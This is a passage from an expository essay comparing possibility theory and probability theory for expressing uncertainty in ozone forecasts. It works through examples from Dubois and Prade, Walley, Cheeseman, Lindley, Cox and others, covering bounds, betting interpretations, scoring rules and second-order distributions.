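Experts often give less than this. Suppose one says "40 to 100 ppb, most likely 60". A common choice is a triangular possibility distribution, which rises linearly from 0 at 40 ppb to 1 at 60, then falls linearly to 0 at 100. The possibility of 80 ppb is (100 − 80)/40 = 0.5, and every higher reading has a lower possibility, so the possibility of exceeding 80 is 0.5. The necessity of exceeding 80 is 0, because 60 is below 80 and has possibility 1.

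Getting a single probability requires choosing a density. A uniform density from 40 to 100 puts 20/60 = 0.33 of the probability above 80. A triangular density with the same range and its peak at 60 puts 20²/(60 × 40) = 0.17 there. The expert gave no reason to prefer one density over the other.

The 0.5 is the highest probability of a reading above 80 under any density with this range and a single peak at 60. Such a density never rises to the right of its peak, so the stretch from 80 to 100 can't hold more probability than the equally long stretch from 60 to 80. At most half of the probability above 60, and therefore at most half of the total, can lie above 80. A uniform density from 60 to 100 reaches that limit, so any smaller bound would be wrong. The same argument for any reading *x* above 60 gives the limit (100 − *x*)/40, which is the height of the triangle at *x*.

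| Chance of exceeding | Necessity | Triangular density | Uniform density, 40 to 100 | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ppb | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 70 ppb | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 80 ppb | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90 ppb | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

*Probability-Possibility Transformations, Triangular Fuzzy Sets, and Probabilistic Inequalities* similarly justifies the triangle for symmetric distributions and uses it to express the uncertainty of physical measurements. According to Dubois and Prade, the resulting bounds are much tighter than Chebyshev's inequality, the classical limit on the probability of values far from the average.

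The triangle also distinguishes knowing how readings are spread from knowing only their range. Suppose long records showed that readings in such weeks are spread evenly between 40 and 100 ppb. Dubois and Prade would represent this by a triangle with its peak in the middle, at 70. The possibility of a reading of 85 is then 0.5, because half of all readings lie at least 15 ppb from the middle. Someone who knew only the range would give the same reading a possibility of 1.

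The argument for the 0.5 bound depends on the distribution having a single peak, which the expert never mentioned. In the Basin, next week's ozone may depend on whether a storm brings snow. The expert might then put 40% of the probability close to 60 ppb, for a week without snow, and spread the other 60% between 85 and 95 ppb, for a week with snow. The most likely single reading is still about 60 ppb, but the chance of exceeding 80 ppb is 60%, which is above the bound. Before drawing the triangle, someone has to ask the expert whether the outcomes fall into two groups.

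The bound is also much looser for narrow intervals than for thresholds. A reading between 78 and 82 ppb has possibility 0.55, the height of the triangle at 78. A density with a single peak at 60 can give that interval a probability of at most 4/22 = 0.18, which it reaches when it is uniform from 60 to 82. The possibility is much higher because the triangle also allows distributions that no expert would have in mind, such as one that puts half the probability on exactly 60 ppb and half on exactly 80. Dubois and Prade concede that the set of allowed distributions contains "arguably too many". They point to Arnold Neumaier's method, which uses a second distribution to exclude some of them.

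If a user insists on one value in ppb, the set at least gives a range for the average, which lies between 50 and 80 ppb across all the distributions in the set. Dubois and Prade favor the midpoint, here 65 ppb, as the defuzzified value. The 50 and 80 have a definite meaning in terms of probability, unlike the percentiles of the area that Clyfar reports.

### What the bounds mean as bets

*Quantitative possibility theory*, on the website of IRIT, Dubois and Prade's institute in Toulouse, calls possibility an upper bound on probability. The statistician Peter Walley, who had set out a general theory of lower and upper probabilities in a 1991 book, rejects the idea that such bounds must refer to a true but unknown probability, such as one for next week's ozone. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), he argues that in most problems nobody can say what the "true" probability would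 be, so it is better to define the bounds by what a person is willing to do.

For de Finetti, a probability is a fair price. Someone who gives an event a probability of 30% would buy or sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Walley calls the assumption that a person always has such a price the "Bayesian dogma of precision". Robin Giles dropped this assumption in 1982, in an early attempt to give degrees of possibility a meaning. Giles (1992), in *A generalization of the theory of subjective probability and expected utility*, later wrote that a strict Bayesian would call a person irrational for declining, out of ignorance, to say which of two acts is better.

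Instead of a single fair price, the expert has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price. Consider a ticket that pays $100 if ozone exceeds 80 ppb. An expert who gives that event a necessity of 0 and a possibility of 0.5 wouldn't pay anything for the ticket but would sell it for any price above $50. At prices in between, the expert can refuse to buy or sell. Some critics object that two numbers demand twice as much precision as one. Walley answers that the bounds can come from quite rough judgments, just as historians can place Aristotle's life between 400 and 300 BC without knowing the exact dates.

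We can also use bets to explain why at least one outcome must have possibility 1. Halving all the numbers in the Basin forecast gave "raised or over the limit" a necessity of 0.8 and a possibility of 0.5. A person with those bounds would buy a $100 ticket on that event for almost $80 and sell the same ticket for a little over $50, losing nearly $30 whatever the ozone level turned out to be.

Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, keep the single fair price but doubt that it reveals everything the person believes. People who have to bet must come up with single probabilities, even if they know little. Smets had proposed a rule for this, which divides the weight on each set of outcomes equally among the outcomes in that set. In the Basin forecast, the weight is 0.3 on "raised" alone, 0.3 on "raised or over the limit" and 0.4 on all three outcomes.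 The betting probability of raised ozone is therefore 0.3 + 0.3/2 + 0.4/3 = 0.583. A reading over the limit gets 0.283 and low ozone 0.133.

Dubois and colleagues then work backwards. An observer who sees only these betting rates can't tell what lies behind them, because many states of belief would lead to the same bets. The cautious choice is the state that assumes the least knowledge. They prove that this is always a possibility distribution and that only one fits. If *pᵢ* is the betting probability of outcome *i*, its possibility is

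πᵢ = sum over all outcomes *j* of min(*pᵢ*, *pⱼ*)

For a reading over the limit, this gives 0.133 + 0.283 + 0.283 = 0.7, the number in the original forecast. The result holds for two of the ways of comparing knowledge that they consider, but the others don't give a unique answer.

This gives possibility a definition that makes it measurable, which Dubois and colleagues admit the theory had largely lacked. But a person who bets equally on all three outcomes always gets possibility 1 for each, even if the bets are based on long records in which the three were equally common. Equal division also returns at the betting stage, where an ignorant person bets at 1/3 on a list of three outcomes and at 1/2 on a list of two, as in the horse race. In Smets's theory, this affects only the bets, not the beliefs behind them.

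### Bounds that possibility theory can't express

Some outcome has possibility 1, and it belongs to either an event or its opposite, so at least one of the two has possibility 1. If an event has a necessity above 0, its opposite has a possibility below 1, so the event itself must have possibility 1. The bounds on an event can therefore run from 0 up to some number, or from some number up to 1, but they cannot run from, say, 0.3 to 0.6. The 95% interval for a winter over the ozone limit ran from about 21% to 73%, so a forecaster who wanted to use it as a pair of bounds would have to widen it to either 0–73% or 21–100%.

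Possibility theory represents a fair coin the same way as a coin nobody knows anything about, because the only possibility distribution that treats heads and tails alike gives both possibility 1. In the exchange that Clark and colleagues collected, Dubois and Prade observed that probability can represent pure randomness but not total ignorance, and that the reverse holds for possibility.

Walley illustrates the drawback of this restriction with a football match that the home team can win, draw or lose. Someone judges that the home team has at most an even chance of winning, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. Many probability distributions satisfy all three judgments, with the chance of a win ranging from 1/3 to 1/2. One of the tightest possibility distributions that cover them all assigns possibility 1 to a win, 2/3 to a draw and 1/3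 to a loss.

| Outcome | Bounds from the three judgments | Bounds from possibility | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Draw | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Loss | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 |

The possibility bounds do not preserve the judgment that the probability of a win is at most one half. Walley points out that maximum entropy does worse in one way, because it gives the same answer it would give for someone who knew nothing about the match.

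Belief functions can express some of the missing bounds. Arthur Dempster developed the idea in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory in 1976. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, recommends them especially where data are too scarce to learn a probability distribution. Like the nested intervals, a belief function puts weights on sets of outcomes, but these sets don't have to be nested. The lower bound on an event is the total weight on sets entirely inside it, and the upper bound the total weight on sets that overlap it.

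Suppose a forecaster has ten equally credible weather scenarios. Three clearly lead to ozone over the limit, four clearly don't, and three could go either way. The weights are 0.3 on "over", 0.4 on "not over" and 0.3 on the set containing both, so the bounds on "over" are 0.3 and 0.6. A belief function's bounds are the necessity and possibility of a possibility distribution when all the sets with weight are nested, meaning that for any two of them, one contains the other. No possibility distribution can represent this forecast, because "over" and "not over" exclude each other and so aren't nested.

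Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, ranks such models by how much they can express and puts possibility lowest, just below belief functions. Belief functions can't represent every case either. Walley describes two tosses of a fair coin in which the second toss may copy or reverse the first. The probability of at least one head can be as low as 1/2, and the probability of two heads can be as low as 0. A belief function would require these two lower bounds to add up to at least 1, the sum of the probabilities of heads on each toss. Even a full list of upper and lower probabilities can lose information. In the football match, the bounds from the three judgments also allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which make a draw more likely than a win. Walley therefore prefers to work with the set of distributions itself or with still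 more general models.

Another weakness is that new evidence can widen the bounds. Suppose a forecaster starts the week with the triangle from 40 to 100 ppb, and a station then reports 65 ppb on Tuesday, so the week's highest reading must be at least 65. One distribution in the set gave 60 ppb a probability of 0.6 and 84 ppb a probability of 0.4, so after Tuesday it makes 84 certain. Another gave 60 ppb a probability of 0.6 and 70 ppb a probability of 0.4, so it now makes 70 certain. If the forecaster updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the bounds on the probability of exceeding 80 widen from 0 and 0.5 to 0 and 1. Walley shows that this happens whenever the evidence rules out an outcome with possibility 1.

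Possibility theorists can instead delete the excluded readings and rescale the rest so that the highest possibility is 1 again. The upper bound then becomes 0.5/0.875 ≈ 0.57. Walley considers this rule arguably more reasonable in a similar example, but it doesn't give the bound that updating each distribution in the set would give. Dubois and Prade defend having both rules. They hold that rescaling suits evidence that corrects the forecast itself, while the cautious rule suits applying a forecast built on general statistics to a particular case.

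### The reply from simplicity

Dubois and colleagues call possibility theory the simplest competitor to probability and recommend it partly as an approximation to richer models. For *n* outcomes, a possibility distribution needs *n* − 1 numbers once the expert has named a fully possible outcome, as many as a probability distribution. A belief function can need up to 2ⁿ − 2. Clyfar's four ozone levels would therefore need 3 numbers for a possibility distribution and up to 14 for a belief function, and ten levels would need 9 and up to 1,022. John Lemmer, another contributor to the exchange in Clark and colleagues, wrote that probabilities are hard to get from experts and that belief functions should be much harder.

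Possibility theory also makes the bounds easier to calculate. The upper bound on an event is the highest possibility assigned to any outcome in it. With a general set of probabilities, finding the bound usually means solving an optimization problem, and Walley acknowledges that these problems can become unmanageable in large systems. *Relating practical representations of imprecise probabilities* (Destercke and Dubois, 2007) lists possibility distributions among several practical ways to make sets of probabilities easier to handle.

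Walley accepts part of this reply. The 1996 paper compares Bayesian probability, belief functions, possibility theory and Walley's own theory on six criteria, including clear interpretation, justified rules and ease of computation. Walley ranks the last of these theories highest and acknowledges that the paper isn't a neutral survey. But Walley also finds possibility distributions useful for one kind of evidence. If we are told only that Mary is young, we have some evidence against her being 35 but none against her being 5. When Walley turns that statement into lower and upper probabilities, the result is a possibility distribution.

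So the restriction does little harm when the evidence only counts against some outcomes, as with a range around a best guess. It matters when there is evidence on both sides. If a forecaster has seen 7 winters over the limit and 8 under it, possibility theory would discard the evidence for one side.

### Deciding with bounds

Suppose a gas operator can postpone some work at a cost of $10,000. Going ahead would lose the operator $50,000 if ozone exceeds 80 ppb. Postponing saves money on average if the probability of exceeding 80 ppb is above 10,000/50,000 = 0.2. The triangular density for "40 to 100 ppb, most likely 60" gives 0.17, so the operator should carry on, but the uniform density gives 0.33, so the operator should postpone. Both densities fit the expert's words, and an operator who saw only one probability wouldn't know that the decision depended on an arbitrary choice of curve.

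With bounds of 0 and 0.5, the expected gain from postponing could be anywhere from −$10,000 to $15,000. Walley's rule is to prefer one action to another only if its expected result is better under every distribution in the set. Here the rule doesn't favor either action, and Walley regards both as reasonable. If postponing cost $30,000, it would have an expected loss of $5,000 even at a probability of 0.5, so the operator should carry on and wouldn't need a more precise forecast to decide.

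In the first case, the rules for breaking the tie give different answers. An operator who compares the worst expected costs would postpone, because postponing costs $10,000 and carrying on has an expected cost of $25,000 at a probability of 0.5. Smets's betting rule gives a probability of about 0.10 from the triangle, so an operator who uses it would carry on. The bounds move the arbitrary choice from the forecaster, who would otherwise have had to choose a density, to the operator, who knows how much risk the business can take.

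Dubois and Prade describe another method for people who can rank outcomes but can't put them in dollars. It places possibility π and the value *u* of each result on the same scale from 0 to 1. A pessimist judges an action by

min over all outcomes of max(1 − π, *u*)

so that a bad result counts only to the extent that it is possible. In the Basin forecast, with possibilities of 0.4, 1 and 0.7, suppose that carrying on is worth 1 if ozone is low, 0.8 if it is raised and 0.1 if it passes the limit. The pessimist's three numbers are 1, 0.8 and 0.3, so carrying on scores 0.3. If postponing is worth 0.6 whatever happens, it scores 0.6 and wins. An optimist takes the maximum over outcomes of min(π, *u*), which gives carrying on 0.8 and postponing 0.6.

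This method requires people to judge whether a value of 0.6 is more or less than a possibility of 0.6, and few would know how. It also ignores averages. Dubois and Prade say that its assumptions are reasonable for decisions made only once, where a good result can't compensate for a bad one. An operator who decides every week through the winter can offset one week's loss against another's gain, so they have more reason to care about the average cost.

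## The case for probability even without data

A forecaster in a valley with no ozone record can't calculate how often ozone passes 70 ppb there. Probabilists argue that the forecaster can still state a probability, as a degree of belief. In their view, the usual case for fuzzy rules and possibility theory assumes that a probability is a frequency, and is much weaker without that assumption.

Peter Cheeseman, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, made this case to AI researchers in *In Defense of Probability* (1985), when many of them were inventing new ways to calculate with uncertainty. He defines a statement's probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes it given their evidence, so the probability depends on the evidence as well as the statement. Two forecasters with different evidence can assign different probabilities to the same event without either being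 wrong, although Cheeseman adds that ideal reasoners with the same evidence should agree.

The frequency definition gives no probability without past cases, and with a single case it gives an absurd one. If ozone exceeds the limit in the first winter on record, the frequency is 1, which implies that the next winter is certain to exceed it too. Degrees of belief work in both situations, and they still connect to frequencies when there are many cases. A forecaster who gives each of 50 similar weeks a 20% chance of exceeding the limit expects 10 of them to exceed it.

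Zadeh argued that statistics can't handle fuzzy sets because their softness has nothing to do with random errors. Cheeseman agrees that a vague boundary has no obvious frequency but denies that this prevents probability from describing it. The British statistician Dennis Lindley went further in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), issuing the challenge that anything the alternatives can do, probability can do better.

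### Getting a number without records

An expert can build a probability from parts. Suppose an expert on the new valley gives a 60% chance of snow cover next week, a 50% chance of a strong inversion if there is snow, and a 40% chance that ozone passes the limit if both occur. If either is missing, the expert gives a 2% chance of passing the limit. The probability of both snow and a strong inversion is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the overall chance of passing the limit is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.134, or about 13%. These numbers are invented, but the expert could give such estimates before anyone had measured ozone in the valley, using the same kind of knowledge as Clyfar's rules.

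Experts usually can't supply every part. They may know how snow affects ozone and how wind affects it, but not how the two interact. Cheeseman fills such gaps with the maximum entropy principle, which typically means treating the influences as independent until there is evidence that they aren't. Cheeseman concedes that this gives stronger predictions than the evidence warrants, but sees a benefit in that, because a definite prediction that clashes with later observations reveals that something is missing. This defense works only if there are later observations, so in a canyon without instruments, a bad assumption could stay in the forecast indefinitely.

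Dubois and Prade wrote their horse-race paper partly as a reply to Cheeseman, who had already considered a similar puzzle. In that puzzle, five unnamed "concepts" each get a probability of 1/5, but if one of them turns out to be two, each gets 1/6. Cheeseman answers that the probabilities look arbitrary only because the concepts are meaningless, and that the problem disappears when each concept stands for a real possibility. This answer is reasonable for horses, which anyone can count, but less convincing for ozone, because Clyfar's builders defined the categories "elevated" and "extreme" themselves.

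Sometimes an expert seems to reject probability because the prior probability has been left out. Cheeseman takes an example from the literature on medical expert systems, in which a doctor agrees that three observations make it 70% likely that an organism is *Streptococcus*. The doctor is uneasy about the other 30%, because the observations are evidence for *Streptococcus* and not against it. The system's designers concluded that a program should measure evidence for and against separately, which is also the idea behind necessity and possibility. Cheeseman points out that they had ignored how probable the organism was before the observations. If that probability was 1%, the observations raised it to 70% and cut the probability of everything else from 99% to 30%. The odds in favor of *Streptococcus* rose from 1:99 to 7:3, a factor of 231. All of the evidence therefore supports *Streptococcus*,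 and the 30% is the doubt that remains.

Cheeseman admits that experts' starting probabilities, or priors, will be rough, but says that they make little difference once extensive new information comes in. A forecaster in a valley without records has no such information, so the prior is the forecast. Cheeseman also complains that an expert may give one estimate and later a completely different one, and recommends learning expert systems directly from data. So Cheeseman's argument shows that the forecaster can always state a probability, but gives little reason to trust the one that a particular expert states.

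### Membership degrees as probabilities

A probabilistic approach also needs a way to handle vague words. If snow measures 9.3 cm, its depth is known, so it isn't obvious what a 38% probability that it is "deep" would mean.

Cheeseman's answer relies on prototypes. Each category has a typical member and an expected spread around it. An object's degree of membership is how likely its observed features would be if it belonged to the category. Suppose the typical deep-snow day has 20 cm, and depths on such days follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 cm. At 9.3 cm, the height of the curve relative to its peak is exp(−10.7²/(2 × 8²)) = 0.41, close to Lawson's 0.38. But at 40 cm it has fallen to 0.04, although everyone would call 40 cm of snow deep. Cheeseman's reading suits categories with a typical middle, such as a species or a disease, but not words like "deep" or "tall", which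 fit better as the measurement grows.

For these words, it makes more sense to ask how likely a speaker is to use them. *Towards a Probabilistic Semantics for Vague Adjectives* starts from the uncertainty we may have about whether "tall" is an effective word for describing John, even if we know that he is 180 cm tall. Similarly, 0.38 could be the probability that a competent speaker would call 9.3 cm of snow deep. At 40 cm, the probability would be close to 1. This is nearly Baldwin's share of yes votes, but it is a belief about what speakers would say, so it doesn't require a vote.

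A forecaster can also use probabilities of this kind to estimate a measurement from a word. Suppose a driver phones in from a canyon with no instruments and reports deep snow. Before the call, the forecaster thought the depth was 5 cm with probability 50%, 10 cm with 30% and 20 cm with 20%. If drivers would call those depths deep with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95, the forecaster can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each pair of numbers to get 0.05, 0.15 and 0.19, then dividing by their total of 0.39. The new probabilities are 13%, 38% and 49%. Under Zadeh's postulate, the forecaster would instead use 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95 directly as degrees of possibility, which leaves out the knowledge that 20 cm is uncommon in that canyon.

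Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, claims that fuzzy methods represent uncertainty in exactly the same way as probability and calculate with it similarly. He adds that where the calculations differ, probability assumes less. A fuzzy system calculates the degree of "calm and deep" from the degrees of "calm" and "deep" by a fixed rule, whereas the general laws of probability leave the answer open until someone specifies how often calm wind and deep snow occur together. But probability often requires more input from the user. A forecaster who wants a number has to supply that frequency or assume independence, and the calculation for the canyon needed a prior for the depth, while Zadeh's postulate did not.

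Zadeh (1985) took the opposite side at the same conference in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*. He asks how likely it is that Mary is not very young, given that it is very likely that she is young. A probabilist can model "young" by how speakers use the word, and "very likely" by a distribution over the probabilities a speaker might have in mind. "Very young" then needs its own curve, because the laws of probability give no way to derive it from "young". Fuzzy logic derives it by squaring the membership degree, so an age that is young to degree 0.7 is very young to degree 0.49. This makes the question easy to answer, but squaring is a convention, and only a study of how people talk could show whether it matches what they mean by "very".

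### Lindley's scoring theorem

The arguments so far show at most that a probability is always available. In *Scoring Rules and the Inevitability of Probability* (1982), Lindley tried to prove that every sensible alternative can be converted into a probability. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers set out his result in detail before answering it in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* (1991).

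In Lindley's setup, a forecaster gives each event a single number *x*, which doesn't have to be a probability. The forecaster later receives a penalty of *f*(*x*, 1) if the event happens and *f*(*x*, 0) if it doesn't. Lindley assumes that the penalty changes smoothly with *x* and is lowest at one fixed number for events that happen and at another for events that don't, such as 1 and 0. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for all the events. A set of numbers is inadmissible if another set would have a lower total penalty whatever happens.

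Take an event and its opposite, with the numbers *x* and *y*. The forecaster can nudge both numbers slightly, and each nudge changes the total penalty by one amount if the event happens and by another if it doesn't. There is almost always some combination of nudges that lowers the total in both cases. The exception is when the slopes *f*′ of the penalty satisfy

*f*′(*x*, 1) · *f*′(*y*, 1) = *f*′(*x*, 0) · *f*′(*y*, 0)

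A little algebra turns this into *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) = 1, where

*P*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*, 0) / (*f*′(*x*, 0) − *f*′(*x*, 1))

Similar reasoning shows that if two events can't both happen, their transformed numbers must add up to the transformed number for "one or the other". So *P* turns any admissible set of numbers into probabilities.

For the Brier score, *P*(*x*) = *x*, and the forecaster should report the probability itself. If the judge squared the reported number before comparing it with the outcome, *P*(*x*) would be *x*², and the forecaster should report 0.7 for an event with a probability of 49%. The theorem therefore allows unfamiliar scales, as long as *P* converts the reported numbers to probabilities.

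Possibilities fail this test. In the invented Basin forecast, a reading over the limit has possibility 0.7 and necessity 0, while a reading not over the limit has possibility 1 and necessity 0.3. The table compares the total Brier penalty for the two events with that of a forecaster who gives them probabilities of 35% and 65%.

| Numbers given to "over" and "not over" | Total penalty if over | Total penalty if not over |
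|---|---|---|
| Possibilities: 0.7 and 1 | 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 | 0.49 + 0 = 0.49 |
| Necessities: 0 and 0.3 | 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 | 0 + 0.49 = 0.49 |
| Probabilities: 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 |

The probabilities score better by 0.245 whatever the ozone does. Rescaling the possibilities doesn't help, because no increasing transformation can turn them into probabilities. "Low or raised" and "raised or over the limit" both have possibility 1, so they would get equal probabilities, and their opposites would have to be equally probable too. But the opposites have possibilities 0.7 and 0.4, and an increasing transformation can't give those the same value. Goodman and colleagues prove that any measure that gives two events equal values but their opposites different ones is inadmissible under every score of Lindley's kind for which *P* is increasing.

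Lindley drew the same conclusion about belief functions and about the confidence levels and significance statements of ordinary statistics. Anyone who rejects possibility theory because of the theorem must therefore also reject much of standard statistical practice.

Goodman and colleagues reply that Lindley's verdict was too sweeping. Fuzzy logic has many ways of calculating "or" besides taking the maximum, and some of them produce admissible measures. For example, a forecaster who gives "over" 0.6 and "not over" 0.8 seems to break the laws of probability. But if "or" means adding the squares and taking the square root, the two combine to √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The squares are ordinary probabilities of 36% and 64%, so the forecast is admissible under the score that squares each number. As the power increases beyond 2, the rule approaches the maximum. Goodman and colleagues use this to prove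 that, under certain extra conditions, possibility measures are limits of admissible ones.

This supports possibility theory less than it seems to. Each approximation is admissible only under a score designed for it, and only because a probability underlies it, as Lindley argued. The most general version of the proof also requires every outcome to have a possibility below 1, whereas classical possibility theory requires at least one outcome to have a possibility of 1. Goodman and colleagues note that, for the measures in their main theorem, if one outcome has a value of 1, all the others must be 0 for the measure to be admissible.

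They also answer by showing that if the judge combines the penalties in some way other than adding them, an admissible measure may not correspond to any probability. Later results have weakened this answer. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, describes theorems that don't need additive penalties. With a finite number of outcomes and any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, each forecast that breaks the laws of probability does worse, whatever happens, than some forecast that obeys them. Pruss's own theorem replaces continuity with a weaker condition and shows that the argument fails without that condition.

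The scoring rule still has to be proper, however, which means that forecasters whose beliefs are probabilities must expect to score best by reporting those beliefs. The definition doesn't require this for forecasters with other kinds of beliefs, so a possibility theorist can fairly object that requiring a proper rule favors probability from the start.

All these theorems assume that a forecast gives one number for each event, and possibility theorists can also reject that assumption. Their forecast for "over the limit" is a pair of numbers, 0 and 0.7. Penalizing the 0.7 for its distance from the outcome treats an upper bound as an estimate. The theorems are strong evidence against using possibilities as single-number estimates, such as reading Clyfar's 0.39 for elevated ozone as a 39% chance. They don't show how to judge a forecaster who declines to give a single number.

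### Cox's theorem and the betting argument

The physicist Richard Cox reached a similar conclusion in 1946 without using scores or penalties. He assumed that the plausibility of a statement is a single number that depends on the available information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "*A* and *B*" depends only on how plausible *B* is and how plausible *A* would be if *B* were true, and that the plausibility of "not *A*" depends only on that of *A*. Finally, he required all ways of working out a plausibility to give the same answer.

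Cox's result depends mostly on this last requirement. "*A* and *B*, and also *C*" means the same as "*A*, and also *B* and *C*", so the rule for "and" must give the same number however the statements are grouped. Any smooth, strictly increasing rule with this property is ordinary multiplication on some scale. With the rule for "not" added, the plausibilities can be rescaled to obey the laws of probability. Cheeseman concludes that fuzzy set theory must violate at least one of Cox's requirements.

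Possibility theorists can agree and still reject the assumption that the plausibility of an event determines the plausibility of its opposite. In their theory it doesn't, as with the 0.7 and 0.4 in the Basin forecast. They consider this a strength, because a forecaster can say that nothing counts against an event without saying how strongly the evidence favors it. Cox's proof also has a technical gap. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a counterexample on a finite set of statements, and Cox's defenders have since added assumptions that close the gap. Most of the dispute is still about whether one number is enough to express uncertainty about an event.

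The betting argument for probability relies on the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to the English philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Suppose the forecaster treats the possibilities 0.7 and 1 as fair prices, and so pays $70 for a ticket that returns $100 if the result is "over" and $100 for a matching ticket on "not over". Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends $170, gets back $100 and is certain to lose $70. Only prices that obey the laws of probability avoid a guaranteed loss of this kind.

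The argument assumes the single fair price that Walley rejects. With separate buying and selling prices, the forecaster would buy "over" for at most $0 and sell it for at least $70, and would buy "not over" for at most $30 and sell it for at least $100. Nobody can use these prices to force a sure loss on the forecaster, because the two tickets together cost the forecaster at most $30 to buy and bring in at least $170 when sold.

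The philosopher Alan Hájek found a different weakness. The forecaster with fair prices of $70 and $100 could also *sell* both tickets, collect $170, pay out $100 and gain $70 for certain. So if breaking the laws of probability is irrational because it exposes people to a sure loss, one could equally argue that it is rational because it offers them a sure gain. Hájek argues that several of the standard arguments for probability, including those from accuracy, can be reversed in this way in their usual form, and that something more is needed to favor the original argument over its reverse.

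Hájek suggests counting bets that a person considers better than fair as well as those they consider exactly fair. Anyone can then find a sure gain, including people who obey the laws of probability, since they would buy both tickets for less than $100 in total. But only people who break the laws will accept a sure loss. The argument from scores also needs to show that no other forecast beats a probability forecast whatever happens. This is true of strictly proper scores because they make a forecaster expect their own probabilities to score best, and a rival that always scored better would also have a better expected score. Both repairs still assume one number per event, so they strengthen the case against a forecaster whose single prices break the laws of probability, but not against one who gives bounds.

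### A coin tossed 100 times and two unknown teams

Whether one number is enough to express uncertainty depends on cases like Lawson's coin and sports match. A statistician who has seen a hundred tosses of the coin and a pundit who has no evidence about the match both say 50%. Lawson writes that probability theory assigns both cases the same distribution, whereas possibility theory doesn't.

Cheeseman had already discussed a similar pair. Someone who knows that a die is fair gives a six the probability 1/6, and so does someone who knows only that the die is loaded toward some unknown number. Only the second person expects more throws to change that probability. In another of Cheeseman's examples, a black box prints decimal digits. The probability of a 7 is 0.1 before the first digit and still 0.1 after 10,000 digits with a thousand of each, but the standard deviation around that value falls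 from very large to about 0.003.

A probabilist represents this with a second-order distribution, which describes beliefs about an unknown rate. The usual choice for events with two outcomes is the Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 1 to *b*. Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is one way to describe the pundit's beliefs about how often the first team would win. If the statistician also starts with Beta(1, 1) and sees 50 heads and 50 tails, the result is Beta(51, 51).

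Both distributions give 50% for the next event. One more head moves the estimate for the coin to 52/103 = 0.505, while one win by the first team moves the estimate for the match to 2/3 = 0.667. The distributions therefore give different predictions even before any new result. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.505 = 0.252, and the probability of two wins in a row is 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.333. So Lawson's claim is true only of a single toss and a single match. Probability theory can represent the difference between the two cases, but a forecast that reports only "50%" leaves it out.

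Cheeseman argues that the difference matters only to someone who can wait for more evidence. For a single decision made now, the best choice is the same whether one uses the full distribution or just its average. Suppose a ticket costs $55 and pays $100 if the first team wins the second of two matches. It is worth only $50 to the pundit, who therefore shouldn't buy it now. But if the pundit can watch the first match before deciding, a win for that team would raise the ticket's value to $66.67, which is $11.67 more than it costs. The pundit gives that win a probability of one half, so the chance to watch is worth about $5.83. For the same ticket on the coin, watching would be worth nothing, because one more head would raise the value only to $50.49, still below the price.

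A possibility theorist can still question the choice of Beta(1, 1). The pundit has never seen the teams play and has no evidence that every winning rate is equally likely. Other distributions also start at 50% but shift by very different amounts after the same win.

| Beliefs about the rate | First estimate | After one success | Two successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): lopsided rates likelier | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
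| Beta(1, 1): all rates equally likely | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Beta(5, 5): even rates likelier | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.273 |
| Beta(51, 51): the coin | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.252 |

The choice can change what the pundit should do. With Beta(5, 5), a win in the first match raises the ticket's value only to $54.55, so the pundit wouldn't buy it at $55 and gains nothing by watching. The pundit knows nothing about the two teams that favors Beta(1, 1) over Beta(5, 5). For the coin, the starting point hardly matters, because a hundred tosses outweigh it. So the second-order distribution is well supported when there are data, but without data it replaces an arbitrary choice of probability with an arbitrary choice of how fast the probability should change. The pundit could put a further distribution over *a* and *b*, but would have no evidence for that one either.

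Keeping every Beta distribution instead of choosing one also causes a problem. The pundit's estimates then run from 0 to 1, which expresses ignorance well, but they still run from 0 to 1 after a win, because the set includes distributions that make a loss almost certain. The pundit would never learn, however many matches were played. To learn, the pundit has to restrict *a* + *b*, which controls how slowly the estimates change with new results, but nothing the pundit knows determines what the restriction should be. If *a* + *b* must equal 2, the estimates after one win run from 1/3 to 1, and if it must equal 10, they run from 1/11 to 1.

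Lawson's own solution keeps both possibilities below 1 to show ignorance about the match. Classical possibility theory, which treats a well-tested coin and an untested one alike, couldn't do this. But someone still has to decide whether the pundit's possibilities should be 0.3 or 0.6, and neither value determines how much the possibilities should change after a first win.

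## Whether the output of a fuzzy rule base is a possibility distribution

In possibility theory, Clyfar giving elevated ozone a possibility of 0.39 means that its probability is at most 39%. This interpretation holds only if Clyfar's output is a possibility distribution. Lawson simply asserted in 2024 that it is, and wrote in 2026 that fuzzy inference systems produce possibility distributions "by construction".

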